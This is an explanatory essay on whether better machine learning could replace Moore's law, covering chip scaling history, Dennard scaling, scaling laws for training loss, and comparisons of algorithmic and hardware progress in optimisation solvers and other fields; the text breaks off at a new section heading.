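# Could Better Machine Learning Replace Moore's Law as the Main Driver of Progress in Computing?

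## What is Moore's law, and what does it mean for a computer to learn?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which has been about two years since 1975. It is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965 and later co-founded the chipmaker Intel. For half a century, computers improved mainly because chips held more and cheaper transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. Machine learning is a way of making programs in which a computer fits numbers to examples instead of a programmer writing out the rules. As progress in chips slowed, some researchers proposed that better machine learning could take over as the main source of steady improvement in computing.

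### What Moore counted

In the early 1960s, workers built most circuits by wiring separate parts together by hand. An integrated circuit, or chip, carries many parts on a single piece of silicon. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) argued that adding components to a chip at first lowers the cost of each one, because they share the price of the silicon and its package. But a more complex chip is also more likely to have a defect that makes it unusable, and past some point the growing share of unusable chips raises the cost per component again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a certain number of components. Moore estimated that this number was 50 in 1965, found that it had roughly doubled every year, and saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years. At that pace, it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

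The evidence was thin. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, points out that Moore's graph had only four real data points, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, plus a single transistor standing in for 1959. The forecast came close anyway. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law*, by 1975 Intel was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components, half of what Moore had predicted after roughly 500-fold growth. (Components then included resistors, capacitors and diodes. Transistors later came to dominate, and most people now count only those.)

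Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke this growth down by cause. Under the yearly doubling rule, the number of components per chip should have risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together make 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which largely meant leaving less of the chip's surface unused. A new type of memory chip had almost no unused space left, so Moore expected at most one more factor of four from cleverness. Without further gains from this source, the number of components would double only every two years by the end of the decade.

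That memory chip then failed because natural background radiation disrupted it. The management scholar Ethan Mollick (2006) recounts that growth slowed almost at once instead of over several years. Moore was right about the new two-year pace, but because the slowdown came early, chips had fewer components than he had forecast.

### Doubling times

A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. With a two-year doubling, one year brings 2^(1/2), or 1.41 times as much. Small differences in the doubling time compound into large ones:

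| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 7 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2x | 128x | 1,024x |
| 18 months | 1.6x | 25x | 102x |
| 2 years | 1.41x | 11x | 32x |

A yearly growth rate can also be converted into a doubling time. Something that triples every year doubles in about 7.6 months, since 2^(12/7.6) is roughly 3. Total growth can be counted in doublings too, which is the fair way to divide credit among causes whose effects multiply. Moore's 65,000-fold growth is 16 doublings. Larger chips accounted for a little over four of them, finer lines for five, and cleverness for between six and seven.

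Geometry helped chipmakers. Components lie on a flat surface, so fitting in twice as many means halving the area of each, which takes a cut of only 29% in length and width. Brooks calculates that after 25 doublings, a chip holds about 33.5 million times as many components, while the equipment has to handle features about 5,800 times smaller in length and width. Digital circuits tolerate this shrinking because each element only has to represent a yes or a no. Brooks compares this to asking whether there is a pile of sand on a table, which still has a clear answer after someone removes half the sand, and then half of what remains. Halving the material in a battery, by contrast, halves the energy it stores.

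### Speed, power and price

People often use the name "Moore's law" for things that Moore did not count. Mollick cites a business and technology journal that stated the law as chip performance doubling every eighteen months, and describes the law's history as "a number of different laws that have replaced each other in succession". Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the future of Moore's law*, remarked that the term had come to cover nearly anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot. We need to separate these versions to ask what might replace the law, because a count of components is of no use by itself. Users got cheaper, faster and less power-hungry computing, and each of those improvements had its own cause.

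Price has the closest tie to the original idea. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", and Moore, in *Understanding Moore's Law*, called it "really about economics". A square centimetre of finished silicon cost about the same for decades, so fitting twice as many transistors into the same area halved the price of each. Holding that cost steady took constant work. For example, the machines that print the patterns became 100 times as expensive over 35 years, but also 100 times as fast. As a result, according to IEEE Spectrum, the price of a transistor fell over fifty years from $30 in 2015 money to about a billionth of a dollar.

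Speed and power followed from a different regularity, Dennard scaling: the former rule that smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so chips could run faster without running hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described it in 1974. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out the arithmetic for one generation of chips, in which engineers divide every length and every voltage by about 1.4:

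- Each gate (a small group of transistors that performs one logical step) takes up half the area, so twice as many fit.
- Each gate switches 1.4 times as fast.
- Each switching uses about 0.36 times the energy, because energy depends on the length of the wiring and on the square of the voltage, and 1/1.4 multiplied by itself three times is 0.36.

If a chip has twice as many gates, and each gate switches 1.4 times as fast using 0.36 times as much energy per switching, the chip does 2.8 times as many switchings per second. It gives off about the same heat as before, because 2 × 1.4 × 0.36 is about 1.

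Chipmakers did not always follow Dennard scaling. They kept supply voltages at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, for instance, and chips drew more power as a result. Still, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues wrote in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that for 30 years designers could count on the technology to rescue their projects. Dennard scaling broke down in the early 2000s while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising, which is the best reason to treat Dennard scaling and Moore's law as separate.

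### How a program learns

A conventional program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. A learning program starts with a general formula that has adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and a set of examples, called *training data*. *Training* is the search for parameter values that make the formula's output fit the examples. The formula with its final values is called a *model*.

A program can estimate the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by one number. It starts with $1,000 per square metre and compares its estimates with a list of actual sales. If the estimates are too low, it raises the number a little and compares again, stopping when the errors no longer shrink. The number is this model's only parameter, and the programmer didn't need to know the price of a square metre to set it.

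Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have billions of parameters or more, but their basic training works the same way. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the steps. The parameters start at random values. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A formula scores those probabilities against the token that actually came next. Backpropagation then calculates which direction to adjust each parameter to make the real text more probable. The computer repeats this over an enormous body of text. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence this simple process produces.

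Researchers measure the work of training a model in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations. Each FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and *training compute* is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. (FLOPs per second measure a machine's speed instead.) By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token of training data. A fairly small model with one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of text, therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs.

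Running the model after training takes additional computation. The parameters stay fixed, and each token takes only about two FLOPs per parameter, or two billion for the same model. An answer of a thousand tokens takes 2 × 10^12 FLOPs, so the training run used as much arithmetic as 60 million such answers. Training happens once, while the model runs at every use, and an advance that reduces the computation needed for one may not reduce it for the other.

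### Loss, and the price of lowering it

The score in the training procedure is the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In Greene's version, each token in the text adds −log₂(p), where p is the probability the model gave it as the next token. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, one with 1/4 adds 2 bits, and one with 1/8 adds 3. The loss is the average, which for these three tokens is 2 bits. It is also the average number of bits per token that a computer would need to store the text with the model's help, so Greene treats prediction and compression as the same task. Loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 2 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 2², or 4, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens.

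A model can score well on its training data by memorising it, so developers need to test it on text they kept out of training. They also need to use the same text for every model they compare, because some writing is easier to predict. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes one such test, in which OpenAI scored 13 of its models on a fixed set drawn from the company's own code.

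Loss does not capture everything a finished model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But loss does not reflect gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

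What makes loss so useful for comparing progress is that it falls in a regular way as training grows. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for that fall. The full versions treat model size, data and compute separately; the simplest uses compute alone:

L = E + k·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant k sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and the exponent a sets how quickly it falls. Researchers estimate E, k and a by training a range of models and fitting the curve to their losses.

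Suppose, with round numbers chosen for the arithmetic, that E is 1 bit, k is 1 bit and a is 0.1, and count C in multiples of some starting run. At C = 1 the loss is 2 bits. Lowering it in equal steps costs this much:

| Loss (bits) | Training compute | Multiple of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | – |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.9x |
| 1.8 | 9.3 | 3.2x |
| 1.7 | 35 | 3.8x |
| 1.6 | 165 | 4.7x |
| 1.5 | 1,024 | 6.2x |

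Each improvement of a tenth of a bit multiplies the compute required by a larger factor than the last. Getting halfway to the floor takes 1,024 times the original compute. If extra compute came only from something that doubled every two years, reaching that point would take twenty years.

The same steepness makes better training methods valuable. In this example, a new method that lowered k by just a tenth would reach a loss of 1.9 bits with the original amount of compute, while the old method would need 2.9 times as much. Researchers call that factor the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses improvements in learning in the same units as improvements in chips, which makes a comparison with Moore's law possible.

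### What counts as a driver of progress

To drive progress as Moore's law did, a source of improvement must be large, repeat for decades and benefit many uses. Many things make computers better without meeting all three conditions.

By the first test, chips set a very high bar. A fall from $30 to a billionth of a dollar is a factor of about 30 billion, or some 35 halvings in fifty years. The second test rules out one-time gains. A programmer who replaces a slow sorting method with a fast one may speed up a program a thousandfold, but cannot repeat that gain every year. Regularity was also useful in itself, because designers of a new computer knew a couple of years ahead how much memory and speed they could buy and, as Brooks describes, planned their products around it.

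The most obvious difference between better chips and better machine learning is how many kinds of software each improves. Cheaper, faster transistors helped payroll programs, weather forecasts and video games alike, mostly without new work by their programmers. A better way of training language models doesn't speed up a payroll program unless someone finds a way to use a trained model in it or have one rewrite it.

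## How much of computing's past progress came from chips, and how much from algorithms?

Computing improved both because chips carried out more steps per second for each dollar and because programmers found algorithms that needed fewer steps. An *algorithm* is a procedure for solving one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two towns. The two gains multiply, so if a machine runs ten times as fast and a new algorithm needs a tenth of the steps, the computation takes a hundredth of the time. Better machine learning is also an improvement in method, so the history of algorithms is the closest precedent for the idea that it could replace better chips as the main driver of progress.

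### The falling cost of a computation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest record of hardware progress, covering 253 devices and starting with clerks working by hand. Its unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, or nearly 43 halvings.

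Almost all of this progress happened after 1940. Before the Second World War, the best machines calculated 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and computing improved by around 3% a year, probably no faster than the rest of the economy. Progress then sped up sharply, most likely around 1944. Nordhaus finds that the cost of a computation fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, so the cost halved about every 22 months in the first period and about every 13 months in the second.

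Computing was progressing rapidly before chips existed. Its cost fell by about 40% a year between the 1940s and the 1960s, as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes and then to separate transistors. Integrated circuits continued the trend and later sped it up. This is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for a successor to Moore's law, because computing kept improving even as the source of improvement changed several times. But each new source was a better switch that could speed up the same kinds of calculation as the one before.

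The figures are less precise than they look, partly because the tasks behind the index changed from plain addition to office programs and physics calculations. Even two modern benchmarks, run on the same 30 personal computers in 1998 and 1999, showed yearly improvements of 24% and 38%. Nordhaus thinks the true fall in cost was, if anything, larger, because early machines could not do most of today's tasks at any price.

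This record of exponential growth required chips, complete computers and the number of users to advance together. Memory, cooling and the links between parts had to improve, or a faster processor would have spent its time waiting. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, and Brooks puts the price of one at about $7 billion. If chip prices stay the same, each new generation needs a much larger market just to pay for the factory. For decades, cheaper computing attracted new users, whose spending paid for the next round of factories.

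### What broke in the mid-2000s

A processor carries out its steps in time with a clock, so a faster clock means more steps per second. Clock speeds rose from about 5 million cycles per second in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000, a 400-fold increase. They then levelled off at around 3.5 billion.

Heat was the reason. Dennard scaling relied on lowering the voltage with every generation of chips, but at low voltages transistors leak current even when they are switched off, so chipmakers had to stop lowering it. If engineers divide all lengths by 1.4 but keep the voltage the same, the energy of each switching falls only to 0.71 times its old value, instead of 0.36. A chip with twice as many gates, each switching 1.4 times as fast, then gives off about twice as much heat from the same area (2 × 1.4 × 0.71). Even if the clock doesn't speed up, the heat rises by 40%.

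Chipmakers still had more transistors to use with each generation, and they spent them on additional *cores*, which are complete processors on the same chip. Two cores can do twice the work of one only if the program divides into parts that can run at the same time. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a job spends time *a* on steps that must happen in order and time *b* on steps that can be shared among *n* cores, then

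speed-up = (a + b) / (a + b/n)

When a tenth of a job must be done one step at a time, 8 cores make it 4.7 times as fast, 100 cores make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. Jobs that repeat the same steps on a lot of data largely avoid this limit, because extra cores can process extra data. Graphics processors, or GPUs, which now do much of the world's AI training, were originally made for one such job, drawing the images in video games.

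As a result, chip progress no longer reached every program automatically. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured how much newer hardware had sped up one demanding type of software. They ran one old program on a Pentium III, a processor from around 2000, and on a modern Intel processor, using a single core on each. The newer machine was about 20 times as fast. Its higher clock speed accounts for a factor of four or five, and better handling of instructions and memory presumably explains most of the rest. A 20-fold speedup in two decades is a doubling every 4.6 years, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a speedup of about 1,000 times.

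The additional cores could help only after programmers substantially redesigned their algorithms, and Koch and colleagues see "almost no automatic benefit for existing codes". As of 2020, none of the leading programs of this type used GPUs, which suit dense tables of numbers, because the tables in these problems are mostly zeros.

Specialised chips were a poor investment while general-purpose ones were improving quickly. Brooks describes several attempts to build computers on different principles, including the Connection Machine and Japan's fifth-generation project. All failed because conventional machines soon overtook them. GPUs were the main exception, since even rapidly improving processors couldn't draw game graphics fast enough. When general-purpose chips improve more slowly, a specialised design keeps its advantage for longer.

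### Has transistor scaling ended?

Brooks declares Moore's law over after fifty years. In the sand-pile analogy, each pile is down to a single grain, which nobody can halve again, even though the manufacturing equipment kept getting more precise. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) also discusses where improvements will come from "after the end of Moore's law".

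The opposing case is that growth continues but slows. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) fits the history of transistor density with a curve whose yearly percentage gain is proportional to 1/ln(t), where t is time. That quantity falls slowly, from 0.43 at t = 10 to 0.24 at t = 60, and never reaches zero, so density keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Moore's law can fail while chips keep getting denser, because it requires density to double at a regular interval, and a falling growth rate makes each doubling take longer. The economists Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, looked instead at what users pay for computation. They found that the cost kept falling rapidly once they counted new types of chip and cloud computing, which lets customers rent machines over the internet. The decline slowed only from the mid-2010s,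 about ten years after clock speeds stalled. By then, more of the improvement depended on whether a program could use the new chips.

### The best case for algorithms

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its evidence came from optimisation software, which airlines and power companies use for planning.

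A *linear program* is a problem of finding the best values of many quantities, such as the output of each factory, subject to limits expressed as simple sums, such as the total hours in a week. In a *mixed-integer program*, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send out. A solver program first ignores that requirement. If the answer includes 3.5 trucks, it splits the problem into one branch with at most three trucks and another with at least four. It keeps splitting until it finds a whole-number answer and proves that no remaining branch contains a better one. Hard problems can have millions of branches, so ruling them out early can save a lot of work. On one test problem used by Koch and colleagues, an old solver examined 687,056 branches and a new one examined 915.

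*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports a test of twelve versions of a solver called CPLEX, dating from 1991 to 2007. In late 2007, Bixby ran each version on 1,892 real problems from companies and universities, with a limit of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours) per problem. All the machines were identical, so hardware could not contribute to the gain. Multiplying the average speed-ups from each version to the next gave a total factor of more than 29,000. Gurobi, a newer solver, was about as fast as the last of these CPLEX versions in 2009 and had become another 16 times as fast by 2012.

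Together, the two factors give a gain of about 470,000 times. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes this as a doubling every 13 months for 21 years. It puts the gain from Moore's law over the same period at about 1,500 times, so on these numbers algorithms contributed far more than chips.

The comparison depends, however, on how chip progress is measured. The factor of 1,500 comes from doubling every two years for 21 years. By Nordhaus's measure, the cost of a computation halved about every 13 months from 1980 until the data end in 2006, which is the same pace as the solvers' improvement. Algorithms improved much faster than the number of components per chip grew, but only about as fast as the price of computing fell.

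There are also good reasons to doubt the factor of 470,000. Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby ran the company behind Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. They add that they know of no related field with faster measured progress over the period. Some of the speedup also came from a backlog of unused ideas, which can't be used again. The largest single jump, a factor of ten in 1998, came when the CPLEX developers went through some thirty years of published theory and implemented as much of it as they could.

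Multiplying the speed-ups between neighbouring versions matters even more. Koch and colleagues cite another researcher, Andrea Lodi, who compared the first and last of these CPLEX versions directly and found an average speed-up of only 68 times. Part of the gap comes from the time limit. The 1991 version solved just 15% of the problems, and each failure was counted as 30,000 seconds, even if the software would have needed a century. That makes the old software look better than it was. Comparing neighbouring versions reduces this distortion but introduces another, because Bixby left out problems that neither version of a pair could solve. Each average therefore covers a different set of problems. Their product, which Bixby calls a "projected" improvement, was never timed and is not the speed-up on any of those sets.

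Koch and colleagues show how much the measured speed-up depends on the time limit and the treatment of unsolved problems. With a limit of one hour per problem, the new solvers were 37 times as fast as the old ones. With a limit of 24 hours the factor was 335, and with a heavy penalty for unsolved problems it reached 8,125. They prefer to report 50, the average speed-up on problems that both generations could solve. This speed-up amounts to a doubling about every three and a half years.

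| Problems | Period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300x | 1,600x |
| Mixed-integer (Bixby; hardware from Hernandez and Brown) | 1991–2012 | about 470,000x | about 1,500x |
| Linear (Koch and colleagues) | about 2001–2020 | 9x | 20x |
| Mixed-integer (Koch and colleagues) | about 2001–2020 | 50x | 20x |

The later figures are probably more reliable, though they have biases too. They may overstate progress because one of the four researchers worked for Fair Isaac, which sells a solver, and because developers had tuned the newer solvers on these well-known test problems. They may also understate it, because an average over problems the old solvers could handle leaves out the most impressive change. In a standard collection of 240 problems, 149 remained unsolved after every old solver had run for a full day on a modern computer.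 The new solvers typically solved those in less than two minutes.

Even after these discounts, algorithms contributed at least as much as chips to progress on mixed-integer programs. For linear programs, algorithms contributed more than hardware until 2004, when, according to Bixby, progress on the standard methods essentially stopped. Koch and colleagues still found a ninefold gain from algorithms over two decades, but this was less than half the gain from hardware.

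The contributions of chips and algorithms are also hard to separate completely. Bixby recounts that in the 1960s, when solvers had to keep their data on tape, they had to follow each branch to the bottom before trying another. Larger machines in the 1970s let programmers use search methods that had been unworkable. Some of the credit given to algorithms in these tests therefore belongs to the chips that made the algorithms practical.

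More recently, improvements in algorithms have begun to limit the gains from hardware. Extra cores let a solver examine many branches at once, which helps less when better algorithms leave fewer branches to examine. Extra cores do little for problems that need no branching, and in the study by Koch and colleagues the new solvers settled 25 of 339 problems that way, compared with two for the old ones.

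### How typical are these gains?

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked beyond optimisation and estimated that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, which would mean algorithms accounted for between a third and a half of all progress. Chess programs, for example, gained around 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and hardware explained roughly half of that. The split was harder to estimate in other fields. The largest number factored into primes grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used to set the records had grown 10,000-fold since 1990.

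Grace warns that many of these estimates are likely to be optimistic, because people write about problems on which progress has been fast, and benchmarks exist for the things that are easiest to improve. The best safeguard is a test planned before the results are known. The choice of test makes a large difference for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers, which look for a way to assign true or false to each variable so that a list of logical conditions holds. In regular competitions, SAT solvers improved by only 5 to 15% a year, so their performance doubled every 5 to 14 years. Surveys that chose their problems after the results were known found much faster progress. One comparison described in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that modern SAT solvers on old hardware solved about as many problems as old solvers on modern hardware.

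Past rates are also a poor guide to the future. Machine learning was one of the six fields Grace studied, and by 2013 its gains in accuracy had been shrinking steeply, although some image-recognition tasks had just begun to improve faster.

In a famous case from physics simulation, algorithms and chips improved by the same factor. The Poisson equation describes, among other things, the electric field around a set of charges, and programs solve it on a grid of points in space. According to *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016), algorithms for this equation and the density of transistors each went through 24 doublings over an equivalent period, a factor of about 16 million. The algorithmic gain depends on the size of the grid. On a grid with n points on each side, an early method takes about n^7 steps and the best modern ones take about n^3, a saving of n^4.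 This matches the gain in transistor density when n is 64, since 64^4 is 16.8 million. On finer grids the algorithmic gain is larger, with no upper limit. But algorithms have almost no room left to improve, because the grid has n^3 points and a program needs at least one step for each.

To measure typical progress in algorithms, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, collected the 113 families of algorithms covered in 57 textbooks. A family is a set of algorithms that solve the same problem. Using more than 1,137 research papers, they traced how the worst-case number of steps in each family had fallen since its first algorithm.

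The size of the problem has a large effect on the answer. A simple way of sorting a list of n items takes about n² steps, and a better one takes about n·log₂(n). For a thousand items the better method saves a factor of 100, and for a million items a factor of 50,000. Sherry and Thompson therefore give separate results for three sizes, with a standard measure of processor speed from 1978 to 2017 as the yardstick:

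| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved more than hardware only for problems with about a trillion items. But the gains were uneven. Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In most of the fastest-improving families, the first algorithm needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the problem. A later algorithm avoided that growth, which no realistic improvement in chips could have done.

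The gains from algorithms also came in rare, sudden jumps. One family of algorithms arranges records in a tree so that looking them up takes as little time as possible. The first algorithm in this family took exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to about n³ steps for n records, and in the same year two other researchers reduced it to about n·log(n). Fifty years later, that was still the best known result. Nobody could have planned for the 1971 improvements the way computer makers could plan for the next memory chips.

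Many algorithm families have no room left to improve. Li and colleagues cite work which found that about half of the problems in a similar collection already had algorithms as good as theory allows, apart from constant factors. Accepting slightly wrong answers allows some further improvement, but in their own survey of 118 problems, it brought a significant speed-up for only about a fifth. Memory use has improved little in 80% of cases.

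The textbook survey probably understates practical progress because it counts only reductions in the worst case. The techniques that made mixed-integer solvers so much faster barely count on this measure, because they help with the problems people actually have but don't improve the worst case. Bixby's test has the opposite bias because it follows one heavily studied and commercially valuable problem. Together, the two suggest that algorithmic progress can match or beat progress in chips for decades on problems that are important, difficult and far from their theoretical limits, but that most problems don't meet all three conditions.

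Chips had the further advantage of speeding up whole programs, which combine many algorithms. Suppose a program spends half its time on a step that a new algorithm makes a million times as fast, and the other half on a step that nobody knows how to improve. By the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, the whole program becomes only twice as fast. A processor that runs everything at double speed gives the same improvement, and before the mid-2000s users could expect another doubling a few years later.

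## What is the claim that learning could take over from Moore's law?

Better algorithms speed up work on one kind of problem at a time, and someone has to invent each one. The proposal is that learning could avoid these limits and take over from Moore's law. If a computer can learn programs from examples, a better learning method could improve all the programs it produces, much as a faster chip sped up all the programs it ran.

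### The original proposal

In *Rebooting Computers as Learning Machines* (2016), Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, wrote that artificial neural networks could become "the technological driver that replaces Moore's law". They would make computers more useful through "a process akin to automatic programming", with physics and computer architecture also playing a part. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by some of the model's parameters, called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a simple cut-off.

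The idea grew out of a plan for new hardware. In 2015 the White House asked for suggestions for ambitious nanotechnology research programmes, and Williams and DeBenedictis (2015) submitted a design for "Sensible Machines". *OSTP Nanotechnology-Inspired Grand Challenge*, their paper, includes a section called "Restoring 'Moore's Law'". They expected chips to keep improving through extra layers of components and new low-power devices made for learning. Buyers would rate a learning computer by how quickly and accurately it learned instead of by its clock speed. Computers might also become more capable by adapting their behaviour faster than people can write code.

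Within a year, that last possibility had become the focus. According to the summary of a DeBenedictis talk in NIST's *NSCI Seminar* (2016), the industry's new growth might come from the computer "auto-programming software" rather than just from more efficient logic. In *Help Wanted*, DeBenedictis and Williams (2016) argued that energy efficiency can't improve forever, so the industry might eventually try to make computers smarter instead, since "the purpose of computers isn't to use energy but to find answers".

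On this view, learning mostly saves programmers' time. *A Future with Quantum Machine Learning* (DeBenedictis, 2018) gives the example of a program that recognises your pet in photographs. A server farm can learn to do this for about a dollar's worth of energy. A hundred person-years of research might produce a more efficient pet recogniser, but nobody could earn back the salaries, because the program is useful to only one person. Experts did put roughly that much work into a better method for factoring large numbers, which many people can use. Cheap learning would therefore be most useful for the many small tasks that never justified hiring a programmer.

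The hardware side of the plan has held up less well. Williams and DeBenedictis thought learning would bog down conventional chips, but later systems were trained on GPUs made from ordinary silicon transistors. In 2018 DeBenedictis wrote that none of the individual technologies proposed for "rebooting" computing had been very exciting. He had more hope for combining machine learning with quantum computing and Moore's law.

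### From running programs to finding them

Under Moore's law, progress came from running the same programs on better computers. The proposal is that machine learning could continue this progress by improving the programs, even if the computers stay the same.

*Software 2.0* (Karpathy, 2017) describes how this works in practice. The programmer collects examples of the desired behaviour and chooses a rough layout for the network, which together serve as the source code. Training then acts as the compiler, which turns code written by people into something a machine can run. The trained network is the finished program. If it fails on a rare case, the programmer adds more examples of that case and trains it again.

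With more data or compute, a developer can enlarge a neural network, retrain it and get better results. A developer who needs more speed can remove half of the network's channels and retrain it, which makes it twice as fast and a bit less accurate. Doubling the speed of a conventional program usually takes much more work.

Karpathy expected learned programs to spread wherever the right program is hard to write but its results are easy to check repeatedly, as in speech recognition. Payroll is a poor fit because its rules are already written down and paying 99% of employees correctly isn't good enough. Karpathy cited an early example outside AI, in which a neural network replaced part of a database. The network was up to 70% faster than the standard method and needed about a tenth of the memory.

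Learned programs also have drawbacks. Developers may have to choose between a model they understand that is 90% accurate and one they don't understand that is 99% accurate. A typical network also does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, however easy, so a learned program can be expensive to run. Progress in learning is hard to compare with progress in chips, because faster chips gave users the same answers for less money, while better learning mostly gives them better answers, or answers no program could give before.

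### Would new algorithms keep coming?

To replace Moore's law, learning would have to keep improving, since one big improvement would not be enough. In *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017), Brad Aimone, also at Sandia, asked whether brain-inspired computing would bring a "one-off" gain, for example in power efficiency, or could keep scaling. A one-off gain might interest a few specialists, but a scalable one would let a trillion-dollar industry redirect its resources.

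Aimone thought neuroscience could supply a succession of new algorithms. Smaller chips had led to better sensors, and the number of brain cells that researchers could record at once had been growing exponentially. More data would lead to better theories of the brain, then to better algorithms and computers, which would in turn help neuroscientists collect and analyse more data. Aimone listed six classes of algorithm, each building on earlier ones:

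| Class of algorithm | Inspiration from the brain | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Layers of the sensory system | Recognising still images |
| Temporal networks | Loops in neural circuits | Recognising video and sound |
| Bayesian algorithms | Feedback from higher to lower sensory areas | Inference across space and time |
| Dynamical memory and control | Hippocampus, cerebellum and other areas | Learning during use; controlling movement |
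| Cognitive inference | Prefrontal cortex | Decisions that depend on context and experience |
| Self-organising algorithms | Development of neural circuits | Building new algorithms automatically |

Some of these abilities have arrived, but mostly not from neuroscience and not in this order. In 2017 the leading temporal networks were LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward through a loop, a feature Aimone had traced to the brain. That year, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which has no such loop and compares the words in a passage with one another directly. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was one of two changes that could account for most of the gain in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023.

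Transformers trained to predict text then took on many of the context-dependent tasks that Aimone had expected algorithms modelled on the prefrontal cortex to handle. Learning during use, which comes earlier on the list, is still unreliable. In a lecture at MIT, the computer scientist Richard Sutton said that the field had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and still didn't have it (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026).

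In the 2017 paper, Aimone acknowledged a weakness in the argument. Much of deep learning's success had come from computer scientists and cognitive scientists working with ideas that neuroscience had established in the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers had studied the hippocampus about as intensively as the visual cortex, but that work had had almost no influence on computer memory. Neuroscience has not provided the steady supply of algorithms that Aimone hoped for. To succeed Moore's law, machine learning as a whole would still have to keep producing gains as large as the Transformer's.

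### A version that can be measured

Moore could measure progress by counting the components on a chip. Aimone admitted that brain-inspired algorithms had no comparable measure, since it isn't clear how to compare a network that recognises images with an algorithm that locates sounds. Aimone suggested tracking how much high-quality training data an algorithm needs as one possible measure.

Hernandez and Brown proposed tracking a more practical measure, the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. After finding that it fell 44-fold over seven years for one image-recognition task, they suggested that an "algorithmic Moore's Law" might exist for optimisation problems that attract heavy investment. Training is an optimisation problem, because it searches for the parameter values that give the lowest loss. AI might therefore be continuing the trend already seen in chess programs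 and mixed-integer solvers.

Hernandez and Brown called it an open question whether there is an algorithmic Moore's law. It would be harder to measure than the original because the problems keep changing. Computers took 15 years to match people at reading a standard set of handwritten digits, but researchers needed to replace a later set of language tests with a harder one after only nine months. All the tasks that Hernandez and Brown measured had also attracted a lot of money and seen obvious progress, so those tasks may not be typical. The measurement can begin only after some program has reached the chosen level, so it leaves out the work of making a new ability possible, which is a large part of what "automatic programming" was supposed to deliver.

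### Is learning just a way to spend faster chips?

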